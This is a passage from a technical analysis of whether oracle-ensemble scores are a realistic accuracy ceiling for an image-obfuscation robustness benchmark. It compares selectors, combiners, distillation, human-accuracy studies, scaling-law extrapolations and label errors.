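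For ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14, the ceiling is at least 80% only if L exceeds M by no more than 0.36 points. M can't be larger than 19.64 points, the share of source images that the pair misses. Since choosing a model for each obfuscation already gives 69.82%, L can't exceed M by much more than 10.5 points. Within those limits, the published scores don't establish whether the error is positive or negative. Determining that would require evidence about what the missed and credited copies show.

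## Whether one system can reach the oracle score

The second premise is that one system could answer everything the pool answers, and the third is that the oracle score is a realistic target. There is some evidence about both from other tasks, where researchers have built real systems from the members of a pool and published the oracle score next to the result. Most of those systems closed a third or less of the gap between the best member's score and the oracle score.

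### The closed share

Results from different tasks are easier to compare as a closed share:

closed share = (system − best member) / (oracle − best member).

The closed share is 0 for a system that matches the best member and 1 for a system that matches the oracle. It is negative for a system that does worse than the best member, which happens often. No selector can beat the oracle, so the closed share can exceed 1 only if the system sometimes gives an answer that no member gave.

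ViT-B8 scores 62%, and the oracle that pools it with CLIP ViT L14 scores 80.36%, a gap of 18.36 points. A hypothetical system that scored 68% would gain 6 of those points and close about a third of the gap. One that scored 80% would close 98% of it. The same score would close 72% of the gap to the five-model oracle and 54% of the gap to the oracle over all 38 models. Reaching 80% is no easier with the larger pools, since the system still has to gain 18 points over ViT-B8.

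Choosing a model for each obfuscation scores 69.82%, which closes 43% of the gap between ViT-B8 and the two-model oracle, but the choice relies on the held-out scores. The best real combinations that Kuncheva and colleagues tested in 2001 closed 40% of the corresponding gap on satellite pixels and 12.5% on speech sounds.

A low closed share doesn't always mean that the system is bad, because some of the gap may come from luck, which no system could close. For example, a router is a program that sends each question to one of several language models, usually before any of them has answered, since running them all would cost more. Suppose five models reliably answer the same 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly and guess independently on the rest. Each model scores 70% on average. The oracle scores about 90.5%, because at least one of five guesses is right 76% of the time. But nothing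 in a question indicates which model will guess correctly, so no router can be expected to score above 70%, and even a perfect one would have a closed share of zero.

### Choosing a member for each input

The most direct way to imitate the oracle is to build a selector, an approach known as dynamic selection. Cruz's *Dynamic Classifier Selection* divides the task into three steps. The selector first finds a region of labelled examples that resemble the new input. It then uses those examples to estimate how competent each member is in that region, and finally picks one or more members based on the estimates.

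The KNORA-Eliminate method follows these steps closely. As *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection* (2018) describes it, the selector finds the K labelled examples nearest to the new input and keeps every member that classifies all K correctly. If no member does, it drops the most distant example and tries again. If it runs out of examples, it uses the members with the highest accuracy on the original K.

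The weak point is the assumption that a member that is right on similar examples will be right on the new one. *META-DES* (2018) reports that local accuracy alone is not enough to get close to the oracle. Its successor, *META-DES.Oracle*, trains a second classifier to estimate competence and tunes its estimates to match the oracle's as closely as possible. But the oracle rates a member as competent whenever its answer is right, so lucky answers are labelled as skill in training.

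Souza (2018), in *An Online Local Pool Generation Method for Dynamic Classifier Selection*, found that selectors struggle to choose a correct member even when the pool is certain to contain one. She attributed part of the trouble to training members to do well on the whole dataset, while the selector compares them on a handful of neighbouring examples. When she instead trained new members around each difficult test input, the selectors picked a correct member more often, and accuracy rose on average over 20 classification problems.

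*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) compared 18 selection techniques with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the most common label among the nearest examples. The selectors were clearly more accurate on 30 datasets, although they looked at the same neighbours, and their advantage came from inputs close to the border between classes. But beating a nearest-neighbour classifier is much easier than beating the best member of a pool.

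Some arithmetic explains why that second bar is so high. Call an input disputed if at least one member is right and at least one is wrong. On all other inputs, every selector gets the same result. Let b be the share of disputed inputs on which the best member is right, and a the share on which the selector's chosen member is right. On ordinary accuracy, with one version of each image,

closed share = (a − b) / (1 − b).

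A selector therefore has to be right on more than b of the disputed inputs before it gains anything at all.

*Unveiling Backbone Effects in CLIP* (Rodriguez-Opazo, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts needed to work this out for five versions of CLIP that differ in their backbone, the network that processes the image. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, all five were right on 21,593, and at least one was right on 42,644. That leaves 21,051 disputed photographs. ViT-L-14, the best of the five, was right on 16,173 of them, or 76.8%. A selector would have to be right on 88.4% of them to close half of the gap to the oracle.

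The selectors that Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tried fell short of even 76.8%. The first used whichever backbone was most confident, meaning the one with its probability concentrated on the fewest classes. Its overall accuracy on ImageNet was 67.46%, against 75.54% for ViT-L-14 alone, so it was right on only about 58% of the disputed photographs. Some backbones are overconfident, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. Calibration reduces this problem by rescaling each model's outputs until its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. It raised the selector's overall accuracy to 74.86% and its accuracy on the disputed photographs to about 75%. Over eight datasets, the uncalibrated selector was on average 5 points less accurate than the best backbone, and the calibrated one was 0.6 points less accurate.

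The oracle correctly classified 4,878 photographs that ViT-L-14 got wrong, and on 2,112 of those (43%), exactly one of the four weaker backbones was right. These are harder still for a selector, which has to pick one weaker model over four others, including the strongest. Blind guessing can't account for many of these correct answers, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but guesses between two similar breeds of dog could.

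*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) reports an equally discouraging result from a very different field. It tested selectors that choose among models for predicting which students will drop out of online courses. In the main setting, the best model scored 76.2% and the oracle 82.5%. Every learned selector scored between 74% and 77%, so the share of the gap they closed ranged from about −35% to 13%. Even the best selector gained less than one point over the best single model, well within the 2.4-point variation reported for that model. A gap of this size was not unusual for the task, since the oracle led the best model by an average of 9.7 points over 16 settings.

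On the obfuscation benchmark, the strict three-copy rule would magnify a selector's mistakes. A selector that chose correctly on 90% of disputed copies, independently each time, would get credit for only 81% of the source images with two disputed copies. But selection is easier than on ImageNet in one respect, because CLIP's advantage over ViT-B8 is concentrated on one distinctive obfuscation. This is why the crude rule behind the 69.82% does better than most of the elaborate selectors.

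### Combining all the outputs

A combiner uses the outputs of all the members. The simplest kind averages their probabilities. A learned combiner weights the members using labelled examples, and the weights may depend on the image. Either kind can exceed the oracle score.

Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested both. Plain averaging of the backbones' raw scores lost 0.85 points on average against ViT-L-14, and majority voting lost 2.2. Their learned combiner did better. It works in three steps:

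1. Each backbone turns the image into a list of numbers, and the combiner joins the five lists together.
2. A small neural network reads the joined list and produces one weight for each backbone.
3. The combiner multiplies each backbone's class scores by its weight, adds them up and chooses the class with the highest total.

The network learns from the dataset's labelled training images, and the backbones stay unchanged. The figures below for the share of the gap closed are calculated from the published accuracies.

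| Dataset | Best backbone | Learned combiner | Oracle | Closed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 62.06% | 68.40% | 81.20% | 33% |
| Flowers | 79.05% | 81.10% | 86.32% | 28% |
| Textures | 55.32% | 58.94% | 69.63% | 25% |
| Pet breeds | 93.59% | 94.58% | 98.06% | 22% |
| Aircraft | 31.71% | 35.88% | 52.09% | 20% |
| Car models | 77.75% | 80.30% | 90.85% | 19% |
| Food | 92.32% | 93.07% | 96.60% | 18% |
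| ImageNet | 75.54% | 76.59% | 85.30% | 11% |

The combiner beat the best backbone on all eight datasets, which no selector, vote or plain average did, but it closed only 22% of the gap on average. With a single labelled example per class, it still gained 4.7 of the 19.1 points available on birds, but lost 0.4 points on flowers.

However, all five backbones learned from the same images and captions, while ViT-B8 and CLIP have much less in common. The experiments of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues with differently trained models are probably a better guide to that pair. Combining a ResNet-50 with ALIGN gained 6.9 points over the better of the two, which scored 76.5%. An oracle can't score above 100%, so it could gain at most 23.5 points, and the combination achieved at least 29% of the oracle's gain. The true share must be higher, because the two models certainly missed some of the same photographs.

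The newest result, *CORE-STACK+* (Mohammad, 2026), started with 14 public image models, removed those that duplicated others, and combined the remaining 6 by stacking, which means training a second model on their outputs. On ImageNet, the best single model scored 83.1%, the plain average 83.9% and the full method 85.4%. No oracle can score above 100%, so by the same reasoning as before, the full method closed at least about 14% of the gap between the best single model and any possible oracle.

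Mohammad also tested the method on ImageNet-C, whose corrupted pictures are closer to obfuscations than clean photographs are. On mean corruption error, a standard measure where lower is better, the best single model scored 64.2 and the combination scored 53.5. Averaging copies of one design trained from different random starts scored 58.7. So combining models seems to help on damaged pictures, and much of the benefit doesn't depend on an elaborate method. The result needs independent confirmation, though, because it comes from a single-author preprint with inconsistent figures. The text gives the improvement over the averaged copies as 4.2 points, but the scores in the table differ by 5.2.

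Mohammad tried pools of up to 20 models, but accuracy stopped rising once the pool reached 14. Past some size, then, adding a model can still raise the oracle score without improving the combiner's accuracy, which is another reason to distrust the 95.12% from 38 models as a target.

If a combiner of ViT-B8 and CLIP closed between 11% and 33% of their gap, as the learned combiner in the table did, it would score between 64% and 68%. The 11% and 33% figures come from ordinary accuracy, and the three-copy rule could raise or lower the result. Anyone could test this without training by averaging the two public models' probabilities on the released images.

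### Training one model on what the members know

The third route, knowledge distillation, produces a single network by training a student model to reproduce the probabilities of a trained teacher model. Developers normally use this to compress a large model into a small one. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) asked whether a fully trained student could learn only what it lacks from a teacher.

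They first measured how much a student model could learn from a teacher. For 466 pairs of ImageNet models, they calculated the share of photographs that the teacher got right and the student got wrong. This share equals the gap between the student's accuracy and the pair's oracle score. It was large when the teacher was stronger, but even teachers up to 20 points weaker than the student corrected about 2% of all photographs, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The corrections also clustered in related classes, which suggests that a weak teacher often has a speciality, such as a particular group of animals.

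Ordinary distillation passed on little of this. Only about a third of teachers improved their student, because the student usually forgot more than it learned. The remedy was to sort the training images:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the student as it was at the start.
2. For each training image, compare the probability that the teacher and the frozen copy give to the true class.
3. Where the teacher's probability is higher, train the student to match the teacher. Everywhere else, train it to match its own frozen copy.

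With this sorting, 92.5% of teachers improved their student, up from 32.5%. A version without labels, which follows whichever model is more confident, worked about as well.

The gains were reliable but small. In runs on the full ImageNet training set, each of eight students gained 0.15 to 0.65 points, averaged over four teachers. Learning from three teachers one after another raised the largest gain to 1.04 points. Roth and colleagues say this falls short of the available knowledge, and they blame the conflict between learning and forgetting.

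The closed share can be estimated from their examples. A ConvNext student at 84.57% gained 0.26 points from a teacher 4.8 points weaker. If that teacher could correct the student on 2% of the photographs, the student closed 13% of the gap, and if it could correct more, the share is lower. The same student gained 0.44 points from a teacher 0.62 points stronger but was still slightly less accurate than that teacher. A student using PiT-B, a type of vision transformer, gained 0.86 points from a teacher 2.75 points stronger and was still almost 2 points behind. The closed share is negative in both cases with a stronger teacher, because using the teacher alone would have been more accurate.

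On training images, which both models had already seen, sorting by confidence alone assigned to the teacher 72% of the images that only the teacher got right and 9% of those that only the student got right. These rates look far more promising than any of the selectors' results, but the experiments with CLIP give no reason to expect them on new images. For two equally accurate models, a selector that did achieve them would close 63% of the gap to the oracle score.

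### Whether the members' strengths can coexist

All three routes start from the existing models, and the second premise doesn't require that. A future model could answer the same images without imitating anyone. The experiments with CLIP contain a striking example. Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues also gave each backbone a new final layer trained on the dataset's labels and left the rest of the network unchanged, a technique called linear probing. On four of the eight datasets, ViT-L-14 with its new layer beat the oracle of all five original models:

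| Dataset | ViT-L-14, original | Oracle of five originals | ViT-L-14, new final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 62.06% | 81.20% | 83.29% |
| Textures | 55.32% | 69.63% | 78.30% |
| Aircraft | 31.71% | 52.09% | 60.88% |
| Flowers | 79.05% | 86.32% | 98.36% |

That is a closed share of 266% on flowers, compared with 68% on ImageNet, 23% on pets and only 2% on food. So an oracle score can be well within a single model's reach if that model is better trained. The comparison makes retraining look somewhat better than it is, because the original CLIP has to match pictures to written class names and may represent a flower's shape well without linking it to the right name. Training on labels easily fixes that, but it can't restore information that an obfuscation has removed.

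Giving all five backbones new final layers also raised their oracle score on birds to 92.56%, and the learned combiner closed only 17% of the new gap. Over the eight datasets, it closed 11% on average, half as much as before, so much of the gap again seemed unattainable even with better models.

The second premise may be wrong because the members' strengths could be incompatible. A model that ignores colour will do well under a coloured pattern but badly on objects that colour identifies. CLIP ViT L14 is consistent with this kind of trade-off, since it beats ViT-B8 on PerspectiveComposition but is 11 points worse on unaltered images. If each strength comes with a matching weakness, the oracle score combines both models' strengths without including their weaknesses.

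Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training, which hardens a model against tiny invisible changes, made it worse on obfuscations, so these two kinds of robustness do conflict. But training on obfuscated pictures didn't lower accuracy on unaltered ones, and if anything raised it slightly. A single ResNet50 also learned to handle all 19 training obfuscations, so any conflicts between them don't prevent one network from coping with them all.

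There is also a general argument that such conflicts can't be absolute, since a network that contains ViT-B8, CLIP and a selector is itself one system. Limits on size, or forgetting during training, restrict what a given network will learn in practice, but they don't rule out a larger network that keeps both members intact. Such a network could still miss the oracle score if a copy's pixels reveal neither which member to trust nor, in some other way, what the object is. The second premise therefore depends on what the copies contain, and the difficulties Roth and colleagues had with forgetting count against the third premise instead.

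### Obfuscations that nobody trained on

Saying that one system can score 80% could mean that the score is possible in principle, that it is reachable with known methods when developers have labelled examples of the same kind of picture, or that it is reachable on obfuscations absent from training. The evidence is strongest for the first meaning and weakest for the third. When Stimberg and colleagues write "realistic", they must mean the third, because the rules of their benchmark forbid training on the three held-out obfuscations.

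The learned combiner and the linear probes had labelled examples from the same datasets on which Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested them. Under the benchmark's rules, a developer would have to fit a combiner on the 19 training obfuscations and hope the weights carried over. A selector like KNORA-Eliminate would have the same problem. The nearest labelled neighbours of a PerspectiveComposition copy would probably be PhotoComposition copies, so the selector would favour ConvNext-XLarge over CLIP.

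Distillation would have the same problem. CLIP does slightly better than ViT-B8 on PhotoComposition, so ViT-B8 could learn something from it, but it would have to learn this from those pictures and apply it to pictures where the photograph sits at an angle on a phone screen.

The benchmark's training experiments show that this kind of transfer is hard. When Stimberg and colleagues added training obfuscations one by one, the held-out scores jumped when they added a related one and otherwise stayed mostly flat. PerspectiveComposition combines PerspectiveTransform and PhotoComposition, but adding each of these to the training set improved its score only slightly. Training on obfuscated images significantly improved a vision transformer's scores on the other two held-out obfuscations, but not on PerspectiveComposition, where ViT-B8 most needs improvement. The team also tried four algorithms designed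 for test images that differ from the training images, and none significantly outperformed ordinary training.

More general improvements carried over better to new obfuscations. A ResNet200 trained on all 19 obfuscations did clearly worse than the larger BiT, ConvNext and ViT models, which were trained on none of them. MixUp, a training method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels, raised a ResNet50's accuracy on all three held-out obfuscations without using any obfuscated images. Within each family of models, the larger ones were usually more robust.

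This makes ordinary progress in image models a more plausible path to 80% than any combination of the 2023 models. ViT-B8 gets 17.5% of the held-out copies wrong. A model whose errors were spread over the source images in the same way would score 80% if it got about 9% of copies wrong, roughly half of ViT-B8's rate. Better models have nearly halved the error rate before, from 45.5% for the best BiT model to 23.6% for the best ConvNext, neither of which had trained on any obfuscation.

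The error rate can be halved again only if most of ViT-B8's errors are on copies whose class is still recognisable. If 9% of the copies were unrecognisable and were spread over the source images like ViT-B8's errors, a model would need to classify all the remaining copies correctly to reach 80%.

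## Ceilings estimated from people, labels and retraining

Oracle scores are calculated from models' answers alone, so nobody has to look at the pictures. It is easier to find out whether a damaged copy is recognisable by showing it to people, or by training a model on the same kind of damage and testing it on new photographs.

### Two unrecognisable images in fifty

To set the strength of each obfuscation, Stimberg and colleagues searched for settings that were hard for a BiT model. They inspected 50 example images at a time and moved to milder settings if more than 2 no longer showed the right broad class.

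If each of the three held-out obfuscations makes 2 in 50 copies (4%) unrecognisable, a system that recognises all the others would score 88% when no source image has more than one unrecognisable copy, 88.5% when the losses are independent, and 96% when the same source images lose all three copies. These figures are calculated from the 2 in 50 and don't appear in the paper. Taken at face value, they put the ceiling well above the two-model oracle score of 80.36%. The real losses in the sample may have been smaller, because 2 was the most that the team allowed.

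But 50 images is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for 2 failures in 50 runs from about 0.5% to 13.7%. If the rate were 13.7% on all three obfuscations and the losses were independent, the ceiling would be about 64%. Per-obfuscation choice has already reached 69.82%, though, and all three rates are unlikely to be at the top of their intervals together. Pooling the three checks is fairer. Six failures in 150 give an upper limit of 8.5%, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 77%. Based on this check, the ceiling is probably above 80% but could be lower.

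The 4% figure also looks optimistic because the team stopped searching at the first settings that passed. Settings that ruin one image in ten would pass a 50-image check about 11% of the time. If the team tried five such settings, each on fresh images, there would be a 45% chance of at least one passing. The paper doesn't say how many settings the team tried. The team then widened each accepted setting into a range, and the benchmark draws from that range at random for every image. Many test copies therefore use settings that nobody inspected, and some of those are probably harsher than the accepted ones.

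The mix of classes matters too. A random sample of 50 images would include about 26 dogs, but on average fewer than one image from the airplane, cleaver and rotisserie classes combined, even though those three classes make up 3/16 of the score. The paper also doesn't say whether the judges knew the labels, and a judge who knows that a picture is supposed to show a boat will find the boat more easily than one who has to name the object.

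A proper test could use just 400 source images, 25 from each of the 16 classes. People who don't know the labels would choose a class for each of the 1,200 held-out copies. Different people would have to see the three copies of one photograph, so that a clear copy couldn't reveal the class of a ruined one. Counting a source image as correct only when all three answers are right would measure human worst-case accuracy directly, including any overlap between the losses. At 85% accuracy, the standard error would be just under two points. Nobody seems to have published such a test on this benchmark.

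### People with two and a half seconds

The team behind *LAION-C* did run a large human test, on distortions of its own. Models trained on billions of web images have already seen ordinary blur and noise, so the team designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online:

- Mosaic, which replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar colour;
- Vertical Lines, which redraws the picture in short line segments;
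- Glitched, which shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels;
- Luminance Checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares;
- Geometric Shapes, which covers the picture with up to 1,000 shapes;
- Stickers, which covers it with up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels of intensity, which the team tuned so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance at the highest level. Some images are therefore meant to be nearly impossible to classify, whereas Stimberg and colleagues tried to exclude such images. The task has 16 broad classes, though not the same 16 as the obfuscation benchmark.

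Nineteen students classified 600 images each, or 11,400 in total. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions so that students could not get used to the tested ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels, and the last column shows the best result among the 18 models in the paper's detailed results.

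| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, against 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best. The 55.2% is the mean of the best person's score on each distortion, so it may not be any one person's score. Each student saw only two distortions, so each best score is the highest among about six people. The paper concludes that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. This holds on every distortion except Mosaic, where the best person was still more than four points ahead.

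Human accuracy would have been a very poor ceiling here. On Luminance Checkerboard, it would have put the limit at 63%, but a model that had not trained on the distortion scored almost 99%. The time limit and the students' lack of practice probably lowered human accuracy, but the experiment can't separate their effects from real limits of human vision. The team suspects that models also use small pieces of background. At the highest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models still get the class right.

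Only one person saw each image, so the data can't show how many images at least one of several people would recognise. That number would be the human counterpart of an oracle score.

### Masks without a time limit

People do far better in an experiment with no time limit, reported in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers covered photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with a grid of coloured hexagons at three opacities. Opacity runs from 0 to 255, so a mask at 128 is about half opaque. Six people classified 25 images at each level.

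| Opacity of the mask | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, average | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet50 fine-tuned on a different mask | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

At the highest opacity, an ordinary ResNet50 fails on almost three quarters of the images, while people fail on about one in 15. So nearly all of the ResNet50's errors with this mask are on pictures that people can recognise. Zimmerli and colleagues used this experiment, like the check on 50 images, to confirm that the damage leaves the content visible.

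The sample is tiny, though. At the highest opacity, six people gave 150 answers, 140 of them right. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 3% to 12%, but it should be wider because they came from only six people and a handful of photographs. The paper says that people outperformed every model at every level, but in its own figures three of the five models tested beat the average person at opacity 64, and the fine-tuned ResNet50 did at opacity 96. People were clearly ahead only at the highest opacity.

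The time limit can't fully explain why people scored 93% here and 47% with the distortions of *LAION-C*, because the students there also had more classes to choose from and much of the distortion was more severe. The two experiments show that "human accuracy" depends heavily on how the task is set up, so a ceiling based on it should be reported with the viewing time and the choice of answers.

Under the strict three-copy rule, someone who recognises 93.3% of the copies under each of three obfuscations, with independent errors, gets all three right for only 81% of source images.

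### Training on the distortion itself

Training a model on a distortion can reveal information that people and ordinary models miss. *LAION-C* tests this in its section "Can LAION-C Be Solved?" with a large vision transformer already trained on two billion captioned web images and then on ImageNet. The paper fine-tunes (further trains) this model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions applied. It then tests the model on distorted photographs from the validation set, which the model had not trained on.

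| Distortion | Average, before | Average, after | Highest intensity, before | Highest intensity, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 56.6% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 6.3% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 8.1% | 14.3% |

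The figures for the last two rows need some caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its summary gives accuracies of 64.4% for Geometric Shapes and 24.6% for Stickers before fine-tuning, but its breakdown by intensity averages 12.3% and 45.4%. For Stickers after fine-tuning, the summary and breakdown differ by about six points. In the other four rows, they agree to within two points.

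High accuracy after fine-tuning shows that the images contain information about the class. With 16 equally common classes, a model without that information would be right 6.25% of the time, however long it trained. A model that gets 90% of new photographs right at the highest level of Vertical Lines must be using information in the pixels. Its accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, and luck doesn't inflate it as it does the oracle's accuracy, because one system gives only one answer to each picture.

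The paper describes the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. That is a sensible guess about models that haven't trained on the distortions, but the images may allow higher scores, and the paper says that more careful fine-tuning might do better. The 14.3% score on the heaviest Stickers images doesn't prove that the rest of those images are impossible to classify, although many of them probably are, because so little of the object is showing.

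If the three held-out obfuscations were Vertical Lines, Glitched and Luminance Checkerboard, with a random intensity for each copy, the model's separate accuracies on them would limit its worst-case accuracy under the benchmark's three-copy rule to at most 51.2% before fine-tuning and at least 88.2% after it. A strong model can therefore fall more than 35 points short of what the images allow, so the 18-point gap between ViT-B8 and the 80% target is not implausible. With Mosaic, Geometric Shapes and Stickers instead, the fine-tuned model could score anywhere from 37.8% to 67.4%, so the ceiling may depend as much on which obfuscations the designers choose as on the models.

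Fine-tuning doesn't show that a model could do this with a distortion it has never seen. A model trained on thousands of checkerboard images can learn to correct for every second square being too bright, but that correction doesn't help with a coloured pattern. It can also learn which leftover cues survive a particular distortion. *LAION-C* says that its fine-tuned model probably relies on such cues in ways that people don't, and advises against using the dataset for training except as a diagnostic.

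In training experiments by Stimberg and colleagues, a ResNet50 coped with the 19 obfuscations it had trained on but did badly on the three held-out ones. Two larger ResNets also generalised only to a limited extent.

Transfer between obfuscations seems to depend on particular similarities. Five training obfuscations, including Halftoning (which redraws the picture in dots or lines) and TextOverlay, each significantly raised a model's accuracy on ColorPatternOverlay when the team trained on that obfuscation alone. Removing LineShift, which displaces strips of the picture, from the full training set significantly lowered accuracy on ColorPatternOverlay, even though 18 other obfuscations remained. Removing style transfer made little difference because the other obfuscations made up for it.

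Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar pattern with their masks. The fine-tuned ResNet50 in the table had trained only on triangles at opacity 64, yet its accuracy on the hexagons at opacity 128 rose from 26% to 87%. Training on one mask therefore carried over to other shapes, sizes and opacities, but much less well to unseen colour schemes. Training on random shapes and two colour schemes helped with new combinations, but new colours still lowered accuracy. This weakness matters for the benchmark because one of the held-out obfuscations is a coloured pattern, although a ResNet50 is a small and old design.

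The obvious missing experiment is to train a strong model on the three held-out obfuscations and test it on new photographs. The result couldn't count as a benchmark score, because the rules forbid such training, but it would give a lower bound on the ceiling. Stimberg and colleagues applied every obfuscation to ImageNet's training and validation photographs, so the images needed already exist. A worst-case accuracy above 80% would show, without relying on oracles, that one system can classify that share of source images correctly. It would be only weak evidence that developers who follow the rules could reach 80%. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the model or its training.

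### A limit near 90% on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) combined two kinds of estimate on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They used barely visible attacks, which can change each colour value by at most 8/255. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test images, a record at the time.

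The first estimate extrapolates from training. The team trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificially generated images and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. For perfectly realistic training images, one version of the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the fit determines. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Converted into accuracy, that remainder corresponds to a limit of about 90%.

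For the second estimate, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had missed. The three people were right on about 64% of them on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole set. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the missed images, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

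The observers also misclassified some of the original images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. To find the images that the attack had spoiled, the team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four observers classified it correctly, or if one did so confidently. They explained that a single correct answer is weak evidence because people who are unsure often guess correctly. By this rule, 1,902 of the missed images were valid and 727 were not.

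This is in effect an oracle ensemble with a safeguard against lucky guesses. It credits an image if the network is right or if the observers pass the stricter test. That gives 9,273 of the 10,000 images, or 92.73%, and the other 727 are ruled invalid. The estimate is higher than the average human accuracy because people differ in which images they recognise. The safeguard does not apply to the network's 7,371 correct answers, so the network may have guessed a few unrecognisable images correctly.

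In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had made a horse, for example, look like another animal. When several observers agree on a wrong class, the mistake is therefore not always avoidable, because the altered image sometimes looks more like that class than its original class.

The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The formula includes a permanent remainder E from the start, and its value depends on one family of networks and one way of training them. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a different kind of curve to the rate at which their alterations fool a model:

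success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

That line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative beyond that, so it can't show a ceiling. Whether the extrapolation has a limit depends largely on the formula chosen. Stimberg and colleagues plotted worst-case accuracy against model size, but they didn't fit a curve or estimate where it would level off.

The 90% doesn't apply to the obfuscation benchmark, where the changes are of a different kind. The attacked CIFAR-10 images were also tailored to one network, so another network would face different images, with a different share of spoiled ones. The second method is more useful on the obfuscation benchmark because the copies there are fixed, so one round of human judgments on copies that the best models miss would serve for every later model.

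### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A model that recognises an image correctly is still marked wrong if the label is incorrect. For ImageNet's incorrect labels, Stimberg and colleagues cite *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of the mistakes models still make. In a much larger audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images contained objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

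A model can score above 88% on the original labels even if 12% of them are wrong. ViT-G/14, the large vision transformer that beat the oracle score of 13 smaller networks, has an accuracy of 90.45%, so it would have to match the wrong label on at least 2% of the photographs. Models trained on ImageNet can learn the patterns in its labels, including consistent mistakes. This may be why supervised models gained at most 1.2% when Volkov and colleagues scored them with the new labels, while language models that accept images gained 5 to 6%.

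The 16 broad classes avoid most of this problem, since a husky labelled "malamute" still counts as a dog. ViT-B8 scores 99.1% on unaltered photographs, so wrong labels alone can lower the attainable score on those photographs by at most 0.9 points. A wrong label affects all three copies of a source image but counts only once, so if 1% of source images have a wrong broad label, a system that recognises everything scores 99%, not 97%.

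Ambiguous photographs could lower measured accuracy more once they are obfuscated. Suppose a photograph labelled "dog" shows a bottle next to a dog that is obviously the main subject. If a pattern hides most of the dog but leaves the bottle clear, "bottle" becomes a reasonable answer that the benchmark counts as wrong. This can only happen when both objects belong to the 16 classes, which cover about a fifth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *LAION-C* removed such photographs by hand.

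Label errors are also more common among the images that models fail on. ImageNet-Hard, the set of images that CLIP misclassified on every crop, was supposed to exclude doubtful labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 5,464 of its images with an independent relabelling and found that 32% had no correct label. In another relabelling project, raters rejected every proposed class for 39% of these images, compared with 6% of the whole ImageNet validation set. The source images that all 38 models missed on the obfuscation benchmark were also selected because models failed on them, so bad labels are probably more common among them than in the benchmark overall.

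A wrong label can also raise an oracle score. If a photograph of a van is labelled "car", members that recognise the van are marked wrong, but the oracle still counts the copy as correct if one member mistakes the van for a car. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a member.

### The methods compared

The table lists the direction in which each method's result is likely to miss the ceiling for new photographs with the same obfuscations.

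| Method | What it measures | Why it may be too low | Why it may be too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle ensemble | Source images that a pool of models covers | The models share errors on recognisable copies | Lucky answers and toss-ups earn credit |
| Inspecting 50 images (Stimberg and colleagues) | Copies that a judge finds recognisable | Models can use cues that people miss | The search stops at settings that pass, and the final range includes others |
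| People with a time limit (*LAION-C*) | What people recognise at a glance | Little time and no practice with the distortion | Forced guesses are sometimes right |
| People without a time limit (Zimmerli and colleagues) | What people recognise with care | Models can use cues that people miss | Few, easily distinguished classes; with six people, chance can also push the result either way |
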